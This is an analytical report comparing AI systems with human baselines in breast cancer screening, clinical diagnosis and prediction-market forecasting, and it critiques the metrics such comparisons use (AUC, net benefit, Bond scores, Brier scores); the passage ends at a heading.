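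Screening detects cancer in 0.6% to 0.8% of women, according to Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021), in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*. It misses 15% to 35% of cancers, some because a reader overlooked them and some because they were not visible on the image. A false alarm means recalling a healthy woman for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy. US radiologists recall 9% to 10% of women, and only 4% to 5% of those recalled have cancer, as Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*. The false-positive rate is about 11% in the US, 3% in the UK and 2% in Denmark.

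Few screened women have cancer, so small changes in specificity affect many women. If 7 in 1,000 have cancer, raising specificity by one percentage point avoids about ten recalls per 1,000 women screened, while raising sensitivity by one point finds one more cancer per about 14,000.

A second reader improves both the sensitivity and the specificity of human screening. In the Swedish mammograms that Schaffter and colleagues analysed, the first reader had a sensitivity of 77.1% and a specificity of 96.7%, while the consensus of two readers had 83.9% and 98.5%. The second reader catches cancers that the first missed, and discussion between the two removes false alarms. The consensus is therefore harder for AI to beat, however heavily one weights missed cancers against false alarms.

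### Google's system against three baselines

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) tested a Google system on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the US. It compared the system's results with the decisions radiologists had made in ordinary practice. A woman counted as positive if doctors diagnosed breast cancer within 39 months of the scan in the UK, or 27 months in the US.

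The system's lead shrank as the human baseline got stronger. It scored higher than the single US radiologist by 9.4 percentage points in sensitivity and 5.7 in specificity. It scored higher than the first British reader by 2.7 and 1.2 points, but only the difference in specificity was statistically significant. McKinney and colleagues showed only that the system was "non-inferior" (not worse by more than five points on either measure) to the second reader, who could see the first reader's opinion, and to the consensus.

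A five-point margin is wide for specificity. The British programme recalls about 3% of healthy women, so a system could more than double false alarms and still pass. A five-point drop in sensitivity would mean about one more missed cancer per 3,000 women screened.

The large lead in the US has a different weakness. The radiologists recalled 19% of healthy women, far more than the national figure of 11%, and Freeman and colleagues could not tell whether the cases were unusually hard or the readers unusually weak. They report that a version of the system trained only on British images had a sensitivity of 56.2% against the radiologists' 48.1%, and a specificity of 84.3% against 80.8%. Because the system was ahead on both measures, it did better in this comparison however missed cancers are weighed against false alarms. The sensitivities are low at least partly because some of the cancers diagnosed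 within 27 months would not have been visible at the time of the scan.

McKinney and colleagues also asked six radiologists to read 500 of the US mammograms again, and compared them with the system by AUC. The radiologists averaged 0.625 and the system scored 0.740, higher than any of the six. The radiologists gave graded scores rather than a yes or no, so each had an ROC curve to compare with the system's. The comparison's weakness is that radiologists read differently in an experiment, where no patient depends on them and cancers are far more common than usual. Freeman and colleagues reviewed five small laboratory studies with 1,086 women, nearly half of whom had cancer, and AI came out ahead of the single radiologist in all five. The larger studies they reviewed mostly found the opposite.

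### The DREAM challenge: more area, more false alarms

The DREAM challenge was an open competition held from 2016 to 2017. It attracted 126 teams, 31 of which submitted a final system. The organisers kept the mammograms behind a firewall and ran the systems themselves. They tested the systems on mammograms from 25,657 women at a health provider in Washington state and 68,008 women in the Stockholm region, and ranked them by AUC. The radiologists had only decided whether to recall each woman, so to compare the systems with them, the organisers set each system to the radiologists' sensitivity and compared specificities.

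Schaffter and colleagues don't give an AUC for the radiologists, so the radiologists' AUCs in this table come from the trapezoid rule. The last column gives false alarms at equal sensitivity.

| | Sensitivity | AUC | False alarms per 1,000 healthy women |
|---|---|---|---|
| US radiologists | 85.9% | 0.882 | 95 |
| Eight best systems combined | 85.9% | 0.895 | 239 |
| Swedish first reader | 77.1% | 0.869 | 33 |
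| Best single system | 77.1% | 0.903 | 120 |
| Eight best systems combined | 77.1% | 0.923 | 75 |

The AI systems in the table have higher AUCs than the radiologists in both countries, but at the radiologists' sensitivity they raise 2.3 to 3.6 times as many false alarms. The two metrics disagree partly because the trapezoid rule understates the radiologists' AUC, and partly because almost nine-tenths of the ROC plot's width lies beyond a false-alarm rate of 11%, where no screening programme would operate. The best single system on the US data did worse than the radiologists on both metrics, with an AUC of 0.858 and 337 false alarms.

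The organisers then added the radiologist's verdict to the combined system's inputs. In Sweden this raised specificity from the first reader's 96.7% to 98.5% at the same sensitivity, which eliminated more than half of the false alarms. The consensus of two human readers did better, catching 83.9% of the cancers instead of 77.1% at the same specificity. Adding the AI to the consensus did not improve it, possibly because the organisers had trained the combination on the verdicts of single readers. The software therefore looks valuable in countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, but unnecessary where two do.

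In a review commissioned by the UK National Screening Committee, Freeman and colleagues considered the DREAM results alongside two other studies that used radiologists' original decisions. Of 36 AI systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists.

The evidence behind those counts is narrow, because most of the 36 systems probably came from one competition, DREAM, which closed in 2017. The total matches DREAM's 31 entries, their combination, Google's system and three commercial products. If that breakdown is right, "all 36" should be 35, because the review used Google's US results, which had no consensus reading to compare with. It left out Google's British results, presumably because it accepted only tests at sites that had supplied no training data. The conclusion that these systems could not replace double reading was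 still reasonable in 2021, but it is weak evidence about later ones.

### How many recalls is a cancer worth?

Salim and co-authors tested the three commercial products in a Swedish study, which Freeman and colleagues summarise. With thresholds set to match the first reader's specificity of 96.6%, the best product had a sensitivity of 81.9%, against 77.4% for the first reader. The other two products each had a sensitivity of about 67%. The second reader had a sensitivity of 80.1% and a specificity of 97.2%, and the readers' consensus had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 98.5%.

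The table applies the published rates to 1,000 women, 7 of whom have cancer, and shows the net benefit for people who consider a missed cancer as bad as 10, 20 or 100 false recalls. It includes the best single DREAM system at its Swedish operating point of 77.1% sensitivity and 88% specificity.

| | Cancers found | False recalls | Net benefit if a miss = 10 recalls | = 20 recalls | = 100 recalls |
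|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best DREAM system | 5.4 | 119 | −6.5 | −0.6 | 4.2 |
| First reader | 5.4 | 34 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Best commercial system | 5.7 | 34 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Second reader | 5.6 | 28 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Consensus | 6.0 | 15 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.8 |

The consensus does best in every column. The ranking of the commercial system and the second reader reverses at an exchange rate of about 47 false recalls per missed cancer. That reversal could easily be due to chance, because the two hardly differ in sensitivity (P=0.40). The DREAM system does worse than no screening for anyone who would accept fewer than 22 false recalls to find one cancer.

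Actual practice gives some idea of how people weigh missed cancers against false recalls. If the American and Swedish single readers had read these 1,000 women's mammograms at the rates they showed in the DREAM data, the Americans would have found 0.6 more cancers and made 62 more false recalls. Preferring the American way of reading implies that a missed cancer is at least 100 times as bad as a false recall. This number is rough because the two groups of women differed. Someone who holds that view would choose the commercial system over the second reader, while someone who puts the figure at 20 would not.

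A newer version of Google's system does much better against a single reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested it on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with 39 months of follow-up. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. Per 1,000 women, the system found 1.8 more cancers and caused about 9 more false recalls, or about five for each extra cancer. Almost everyone involved in screening would consider a missed cancer worse than five false recalls, and by that standard the system is better than the first reader.

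That calculation assumes that doctors find the cancer whenever they recall a woman who has one. If further tests found only half of the extra cancers, the break-even point would rise to about 11 recalls, which is still low. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold because the new images differed too much from the old ones. An operating point measured on stored images may therefore not hold in a clinic.

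### The MASAI trial

Studies of stored mammograms cannot show how radiologists will act once the software is in use. McKinney and colleagues simulated double reading with their system in place of the second reader and found that it would cut that reader's workload by 88%. Freeman and colleagues excluded such simulations because they depend on assumptions about how radiologists would behave.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI as part of a whole screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026).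 The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. It never cleared a woman without a radiologist, which was a sensible precaution. In three older studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, using AI alone to clear about half of the women would have missed 10%, 4% and 0% of the cancers that radiologists had found.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The detection figures below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026). The recall rates come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) and cover only the first 80,033 women.

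| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |

Radiologists with AI support detected 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. Specificity was the same, so net benefit favours AI support however cancers are weighed against recalls. This is a stronger result than any in the reader studies because the baseline was two radiologists doing their normal work. However, the trial tested radiologists with AI and had no group in which software replaced a reader outright. It also had no group with a single unaided reader, so it gives no direct estimate of what AI support would add in the US.

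### Why interval cancers matter

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. On average, they have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. They also cannot result from overdiagnosis at screening, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms.

A reader study can count an interval cancer as "caught" whenever the software gave the earlier mammogram a high score, even though that score does not show that anyone could have found the cancer at the time. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 69% of cases, the radiologists saw nothing abnormal even in hindsight. A woman recalled because of such a mammogram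 might have further tests that find no cancer.

In a Norwegian study, two versions of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to about 45% of the mammograms that preceded interval cancers, but in MASAI interval cancers fell by only 12% (95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise). An upgrade can also improve a system's score without helping the women whose cancers screening misses. In the Norwegian study, the newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers radiologists had already detected (93.5% against 87.1%) but to no more of the interval cancers.

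MASAI was designed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. The AI group had about 82 interval cancers, against 93 in the control group. It also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread locally (38 against 48). Those differences favour AI, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive.

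By contrast, the rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (P=0.031). Sensitivity here means cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, so every extra cancer found raises it, even a harmless one. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Around two-thirds of the gain therefore came from detecting more cancers, and the rest from fewer interval cancers.

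### Overdiagnosis

Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women and was followed by 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. If these point estimates are right, most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening or later, and finding them early may have spared women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Net benefit does not distinguish between these cases, because it counts every cancer found as a gain.

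The European position paper notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. MASAI's results partly support this, because the gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, while the type of tumour most associated with overdiagnosis is low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not spread beyond the milk ducts. But a slow-growing invasive cancer that would never have caused harm would also be small and confined to the breast when screening found it. Published estimates of overdiagnosis in ordinary screening range from 1% to 54% of the cancers detected, so the size of the problem was unclear even before AI was introduced.

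Later screening rounds could help to show whether AI support mainly brings diagnoses forward or leads to overdiagnosis. If it mainly brings them forward, women screened with AI support should have fewer cancers at their next screenings than women screened without it, and the totals in the two groups should converge. A gap that persisted for many years would suggest overdiagnosis.

### Other trials

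In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and AI software acted as an independent third reader that could send a case to the consensus meeting. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), this triple reading did better than conventional double reading. The European position paper also cites two studies of AI-supported reading in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. In one of them, false positives fell by 32%. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of these gains.

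The randomised trial ScreenTrustMRI used AI to look for cancers that mammograms had missed. It took women with a negative mammogram whose AI score was in the top 6.9% and randomly offered some of them an MRI scan (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, 2024). Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate of "early detection failure" among women who had the scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. So some high AI scores point to cancers that doctors can find if they use a better test than another look at the mammogram. Both groups had high scores, so the result measures how much the MRI helped, not how well the AI chose the women.

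In November 2026, England launched a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The trial, called EDITH, has begun recruiting (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes it as a test of whether software can replace the second reader, which MASAI did not examine. England screens women every three years, so interval cancers among the last women to join cannot be fully counted before late 2032.

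## Language models against physicians at diagnosis

A radiologist reading a mammogram decides whether or not to recall the woman, while a doctor making a diagnosis has thousands of options and usually begins with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Anyone scoring such a list has to decide how much credit to give a correct diagnosis in fourth place and whether to deduct points for the wrong ones. Two 2026 studies in *Science* made these choices differently, and in both, a language model had a higher overall score than the doctors.

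### Six experiments with o1

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. The first experiment used 143 clinicopathological conferences, difficult real cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes for teaching. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%.

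In four further experiments, the researchers compared the model with clinicians who had answered the same cases in earlier studies. These are some of the preprint's results:

| Cases | Score | o1-preview | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases in four stages | Perfect marks for written reasoning | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
| 18 of those cases | Median share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses listed at triage | 92% | No significant difference |
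| 5 cases about managing a patient | Median points on a checklist | 86% | 34% |
| 6 older diagnostic cases | Median points on a rubric | 97% | 74% (P=0.055) |

The preprint calls the model's performance superhuman in every experiment, but the second and fourth rows do not support that. *Science* published the study in April 2026 without "superhuman" in the title.

In the remaining experiment with earlier clinicians, the model estimated the probability of each of four conditions before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Its average error was smaller than that of 553 clinicians on 11 of the 12 estimates. The exception was a urinary tract infection after a positive test, where the reference probability was at most 8.3%. The clinicians' median estimate was 80% and the model's was 90%. A doctor who believed either number would probably prescribe antibiotics, so scoring only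 the decision would produce a tie. For breast cancer after a positive test, the reference range was 3% to 9%. The model's median estimate was 2.8% and the clinicians' was 50%, a difference that could easily change what a doctor does next.

### Credit for long lists

Brodeur and colleagues graded lists of diagnoses with the Bond score, which runs from 0 to 5. A list gets a 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis at any position. In one of the journal's cases, the patient had an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The model's list received a 5 even though it ranked the correct infection third, after anthrax of the skin and tularemia.

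If a list of diagnoses counts as correct whenever it includes the right one, adding a diagnosis can raise the score but never lower it. The rule therefore works like sensitivity without specificity, and listing every possible diagnosis is like flagging every patient. Suppose a doctor names the correct diagnosis first in 55% of cases and among the first three in 75%, then stops. A model scores 50% and 70% on the same measures, but continues to ten diagnoses and reaches 84%. The model then wins by nine points because its list is longer, even though the doctor did better on both the first diagnosis and the first three.

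*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique written under the name allenlimd, estimates how much o1-preview's accuracy rises when its first ten answers count instead of only its first. Citing the published paper's supplement, it reports that the model's first answer was correct in 66.3% of 101 cases that physicians had also attempted, and that one of its first ten was correct in 81.2%. The gap is larger in the preprint's figures for all 143 cases, which are 52% and 78.3%. These figures don't show whether list length changes who comes out ahead, because they don't include physicians' results at the same list lengths.

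The checklist for the five management cases has a similar problem. One question, about a patient losing weight unintentionally, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for excessive or wrong tests. Ordering a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. allenlimd argues that this scoring explains much of the study's most quoted result, that the model scored 89% and physicians 34% in the published version.

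Answer length probably accounts for some of that gap, but not all of it. GPT-4, an older model that also tends to write long answers, had a median of 42% on the same checklist. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 did no better, at 41%. Unless o1-preview's answers were much longer than GPT-4's, some of its lead must come from choosing better items.

A checklist without deductions can overlook the expense of a test plan and its burden on the patient. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, o1-preview suggested four specialist consultations and more than 30 tests in eight categories, including a possible bone marrow biopsy. The graders rated the plan "helpful", which scored 1 out of 2.

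Other rules for scoring a differential, the list of possible diagnoses, can make models look worse. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, describes a study in which language models were good at naming the final diagnosis but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The researchers gave a model more information even after it had failed at the differential, so it could still get the final diagnosis right. Scores for the final diagnosis alone would not have shown this weakness.

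A fairer comparison would cap every list at the same length and report the first answer separately. Asking for a probability for each diagnosis would be better still, because a proper scoring rule could then give a confident correct answer a higher score than one listed among nine others. It would also remove the incentive to pad the list, since any probability assigned to an unlikely diagnosis has to come from a more likely one.

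### Emergency patients at three stages

The sixth experiment avoided several of these problems. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected patients whom a Boston hospital had admitted from its emergency department to general medicine or medical intensive care. The preprint covers 79 patients and the published paper 76. O1, a newer version of the model, and two experienced internal medicine physicians read the same records and listed up to five diagnoses at triage, at the emergency doctor's evaluation and at admission.

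Two other physicians had already worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the full record, including follow-up visits. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The disguise worked, as both graders answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time when the researchers asked them to guess. In the published results, which allenlimd gives for the first and last stages, these were the shares of lists that contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it:

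| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

allenlimd describes these as cases in which the correct diagnosis was at the top of the list, but the Bond score gives credit for any of the five places. The cap limits the advantage of listing more, though a physician who stopped at three would still be at a disadvantage.

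o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician at triage, and the difference at admission was two. By chance alone, two independent groups of 76 patients would differ by nine or more correct diagnoses about one time in eight. This comparison is somewhat more precise because o1 and the physicians judged the same patients, but the study is small and included only two physicians.

Critics explain the model's shrinking lead in different ways. allenlimd thinks the model's advantage is greatest when information is scarce. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, points out that the physicians were internists, who rarely work at triage but regularly diagnose patients at admission, where the model's lead disappeared. The study cannot separate these explanations, because the later stages both provided more information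 and fit the internists' specialty better. Testing emergency physicians at triage would help separate them.

Another, simpler reason the results converged is that by the last stage, the records included the admitting team's assessment and plan. Everyone could read the treating doctors' diagnosis, so the score partly measured how well readers used it.

### Missed emergencies

Panthagani objects mainly to the metric. When a patient has chest pain, an emergency doctor first wants to know whether the cause could be fatal. With only five places on the list, the doctor may include a rare but deadly condition and leave out heartburn. If the patient has heartburn, the list counts as wrong even though the doctor did the job properly. Panthagani suggests measuring how often a doctor or model misses a deadly diagnosis.

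In a hypothetical example, two doctors each see the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a life-threatening emergency. Doctor A lists the most likely conditions, while Doctor B prioritizes dangerous ones and orders more urgent tests to rule them out.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed, 900 ordinary patients | 720 | 540 |
| Correct diagnosis listed, 100 emergencies | 80 | 95 |
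| Accuracy | 80% | 63.5% |
| Missed emergencies | 20 | 5 |
| Patients with needless urgent tests | 100 | 400 |
| Total harm | 2,280 | 1,260 |

The last row weights errors by harm, counting a missed emergency as 100 units and a missed ordinary diagnosis or a round of needless tests as 1 unit each. By this measure, Doctor B does little more than half as much harm as Doctor A, despite being much less accurate. Doctor A is better only if someone considers a missed emergency less than 32 times as bad as either of the other errors, and few people would set the weight that low for a missed heart attack. Leaving needless tests out of the calculation would lower that threshold to 12 and make a doctor who tested everyone for everything look ideal.

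The o1 study's closest result to this metric is for "cannot-miss" diagnoses. On the same set of teaching cases, the model had a very large lead in written reasoning but no significant lead in listing dangerous conditions at triage. Changing the metric removed the clear win but did not reverse it. With only 18 cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. It also rewarded long lists, since naming a dangerous condition was not penalized.

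Panthagani's objection may apply less strongly to the study's emergency patients than to those in a typical waiting room. The hospital had admitted all of them, so the sample left out people who went home with heartburn, and more of the correct diagnoses were probably serious. But it also left out patients admitted to surgery. Rescoring the existing lists for missed emergencies would be informative and take little work, although 76 patients may include too few such emergencies to show whether o1 or the physicians missed fewer.

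The researchers concede part of the objection. They call the experiment a proof of concept in the preprint and write that emergency decisions mostly concern triage, immediate treatment and where to send the patient, "not diagnostic accuracy". Brodeur warns in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model could name the right diagnosis "but also suggest unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to harm".

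Adam Rodman, another of the researchers, mainly concludes in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model works with the messy records of a real emergency department. This addresses the complaint that earlier tests relied on tidy, edited cases, but it does not show that the model would miss fewer emergencies.

### MAI-DxO: one diagnosis at the end

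In the o1 study, the model read information that other people had gathered. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested whether AI could also decide what information to gather. They turned 304 of the same journal's case conferences into an interactive exercise. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to one diagnosis.

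A language model with access to the full case supplies the answers. When someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would reveal that the test was unlikely to help with the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the model's responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

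Microsoft's MAI-DxO system prompts a single language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of hypotheses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper options and one checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, used alone, suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered brain scans and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

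Another language model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and only a 4 or 5 counts as correct. Adding an unrelated diagnosis to a correct one lowers the score to 3, which counts as wrong. Physicians who checked 112 of these scores disagreed with five, and in four of those they thought the grading was too strict. Long lists of diagnoses and lenient grading therefore can't explain much of MAI-DxO's lead.

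The human baseline is a more serious concern. In the preprint, it consisted of 21 American and British generalists with a median of 12 years' experience, who worked without search engines, language models or other outside resources. They had no time limit on any case, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of under 12 minutes on each. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, and the best physician reached 41%.

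Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the restrictions took away the textbooks and colleagues that modern doctors rely on, and that 21 physicians were too few for broad conclusions. The number of physicians matters less than the restrictions, because the physicians made 764 diagnoses in total and even the best scored less than half as high as MAI-DxO. Nori and colleagues had banned searching because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. They also acknowledged that a generalist would normally refer many such patients to a specialist, and asked whether AI should be compared with one physician or a hospital team.

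The version *Science* published in October 2026 used a stronger baseline and added more ordinary cases. The published figures here come from ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026).

| Version | Cases | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 2025 | Journal cases, no outside resources for physicians | 19.9% | 85.5% |
| *Science*, 2026 | Journal cases, reference materials allowed | 36.1% | 83.2% |
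| *Science*, 2026 | 325 emergency department admission records | 46.8% | 80.3% |

MAI-DxO's lead fell from 66 percentage points in the preprint to a still very large 47 on the journal's cases, almost entirely because the physicians were better equipped and scored higher. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. It was 2.3 times as accurate on the journal's cases, down from 4.3 times in the preprint, and 1.7 times as accurate on the emergency records.

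Nori and colleagues also could not measure false alarms with the journal's cases, because none of those patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. A system that flagged a rare disease in every patient with a headache would lose no accuracy on this benchmark. The emergency records are a better test, but patients admitted to a hospital are still much sicker than most people who visit a doctor.

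### Accuracy at equal cost

Nori and colleagues also estimated what each diagnosis cost. They charged $300 for each visit, during which the doctor or system could ask any number of questions, and priced the tests from a large American health system's 2023 price list. This penalises ordering every available test, which accuracy alone would encourage. The preprint gives these results:

| | Accuracy | Cost per case |
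|---|---|---|
| Physicians without outside resources | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| o3 on its own | 78.6% | $7,850 |

The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI results cover all 304. This probably did not favour the AI systems, because they tended to do better on the recent cases than on the full set.

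Used alone, o3 was far more accurate than the physicians but spent $4,887 more per case, or about $8,300 for each extra correct diagnosis. If it had been the only AI system tested, the better choice would have depended on whether a correct diagnosis was worth that much. MAI-DxO with a budget was both more accurate and cheaper than the physicians, so it comes out ahead whatever a correct diagnosis is worth. The older GPT-4o also beat the physicians on both measures, though by smaller margins than MAI-DxO.

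The combined panels, which produce the preprint's headline accuracy, are 5.6 points more accurate than the budgeted version but cost $4,788 more per case, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That might be worthwhile for a patient with a treatable cancer, but few health systems would pay it routinely. The budgeted version is therefore more relevant for most purposes.

These costs cover only visits and tests. They exclude the consequences of a wrong diagnosis, which can include useless treatment, further appointments and lasting injury. Including those consequences would probably increase MAI-DxO's advantage, since the physicians were wrong much more often. The costs also exclude pain, delay and the risks of invasive tests, except to the extent that riskier tests cost more. Including these could work against whichever side orders more invasive tests.

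### Benchmarks that score harm

Some newer studies grade medical advice by the harm it could do. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) uses 1,100 tasks drawn from cases in which a primary care doctor consulted a specialist. Experts in ten specialties supplied 12,747 ratings of 4,249 possible actions. The researchers tested 20 language models and four AI tools designed for clinicians. Following the worst system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases.

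That figure does not show that doctors are safer. In a randomised experiment with 101 American generalists, physicians with AI help scored higher than those with conventional resources, but lower than many of the AI systems working alone. On this benchmark, scoring potential harm gives the same broad ranking as scoring accuracy.

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, reports a similar result. Clinicians scored 2.76 for accuracy and expert knowledge and 3.16 for limiting the extent of possible harm (higher is better), while all the language models scored above 4.25 on both. The clinicians were somewhat closer to the models on harm, but still well behind. However, the cases were written, and a clinician who writes a short answer may leave out precautions they would take with a real patient.

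*First, do NOHARM* also complicates the criticism of long lists. More than 80% of the severe errors it recorded were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed. If that is typical, a score that rewards completeness measures much of what matters for safety, and a doctor's short, focused answer can be more dangerous than a long list. However, while an unnecessary test seldom causes severe harm to one patient, a system that recommends it to thousands can still do a good deal of damage in total.

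Harm is hard to measure, especially when language models do the grading. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of models to grade medical answers for harm, cites an earlier finding that different models barely agreed on absolute scores, though each was consistent with itself. Agreement between models was 0.042, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One AI judge might therefore rank two sets of answers the same way every time, while another ranks them in the opposite order.

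## Language models against prediction markets: squared error, calibration and profit

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract that costs 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%, so researchers can use the price as a human baseline and score it by the same rules as a model's forecasts. They can also test whether betting on the model's forecasts would have made money.

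### Google's internal market

*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) compared PaLM 2, an early Google language model whose training data ended in July 2022, with a market in which more than 2,000 Google employees trade a virtual currency. The main test used 78 questions that were open on 1 August 2022, and the human forecast was the market's estimate on that day. The researchers left out questions about Google because the employees had inside knowledge.

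A simple prompt gave PaLM 2 the details of each question and asked for a probability. More elaborate prompts, based on the habits of good human forecasters, produced worse scores.

| | Market | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 0.328 | 0.253 |
| Brier score, all questions | 0.1334 | 0.1221 |
| Brier score, events that happened | 0.2592 | 0.3407 |
| Brier score, events that did not | 0.0901 | 0.0503 |
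| Average of the last two rows | 0.1746 | 0.1955 |

PaLM 2 beat the market on the ordinary Brier score, but the market did better on the weighted Brier score (last row), which gives Yes and No outcomes equal weight. Pratt and colleagues think PaLM 2 was biased towards low probabilities, which helped its ordinary score because most of the events did not happen.

The winner depends on the share of questions that resolve Yes. The market was better by 0.0815 on events that happened and worse by 0.0398 on those that did not. If a share $w$ resolve Yes, the two sides tie when $0.0815\,w = 0.0398\,(1-w)$, which gives $w \approx 0.33$. The published scores imply that about 26% of the 78 questions resolved Yes. Those questions came from a set of 351, of which 40% resolved Yes. With that mix, and the same scores on each kind of question, the market would have won with a score of 0.158 against 0.166.

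To test for the bias, the researchers reversed every question, so that "Candidate A becomes president" became "Candidate A does not become president", and then subtracted PaLM 2's answers from 1. A consistent forecaster would end up with the same probabilities and Brier score as before. PaLM 2's average forecast instead rose from 0.25 to 0.40, and its Brier score worsened to 0.1814, which moved it from ahead of the market to far behind. On average, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to only 0.86.

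The test is good evidence of a bias, but Pratt and colleagues go too far when they attribute the model's low Brier score to that bias and not to forecasting ability. Someone who gave every question the same probability could not have scored better than about 0.19, so PaLM 2 must have had some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The market was also biased, with an average forecast about seven points too high. Subtracting seven points from every market forecast would have improved the market's score by about 0.005, a little less than half of PaLM 2's lead.

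The lead could also be luck. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) estimate in *Foresight Arena* that reliably detecting a lead of 0.02 over a market takes about 350 resolved predictions, and that detecting a lead of 0.01 takes about four times as many. PaLM 2 led by 0.011 on 78 questions. It also won on a separate test set, with a score of 0.1062 against 0.1413, which makes luck less likely, though the same bias may have helped it there.

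### What the weighted score rewards

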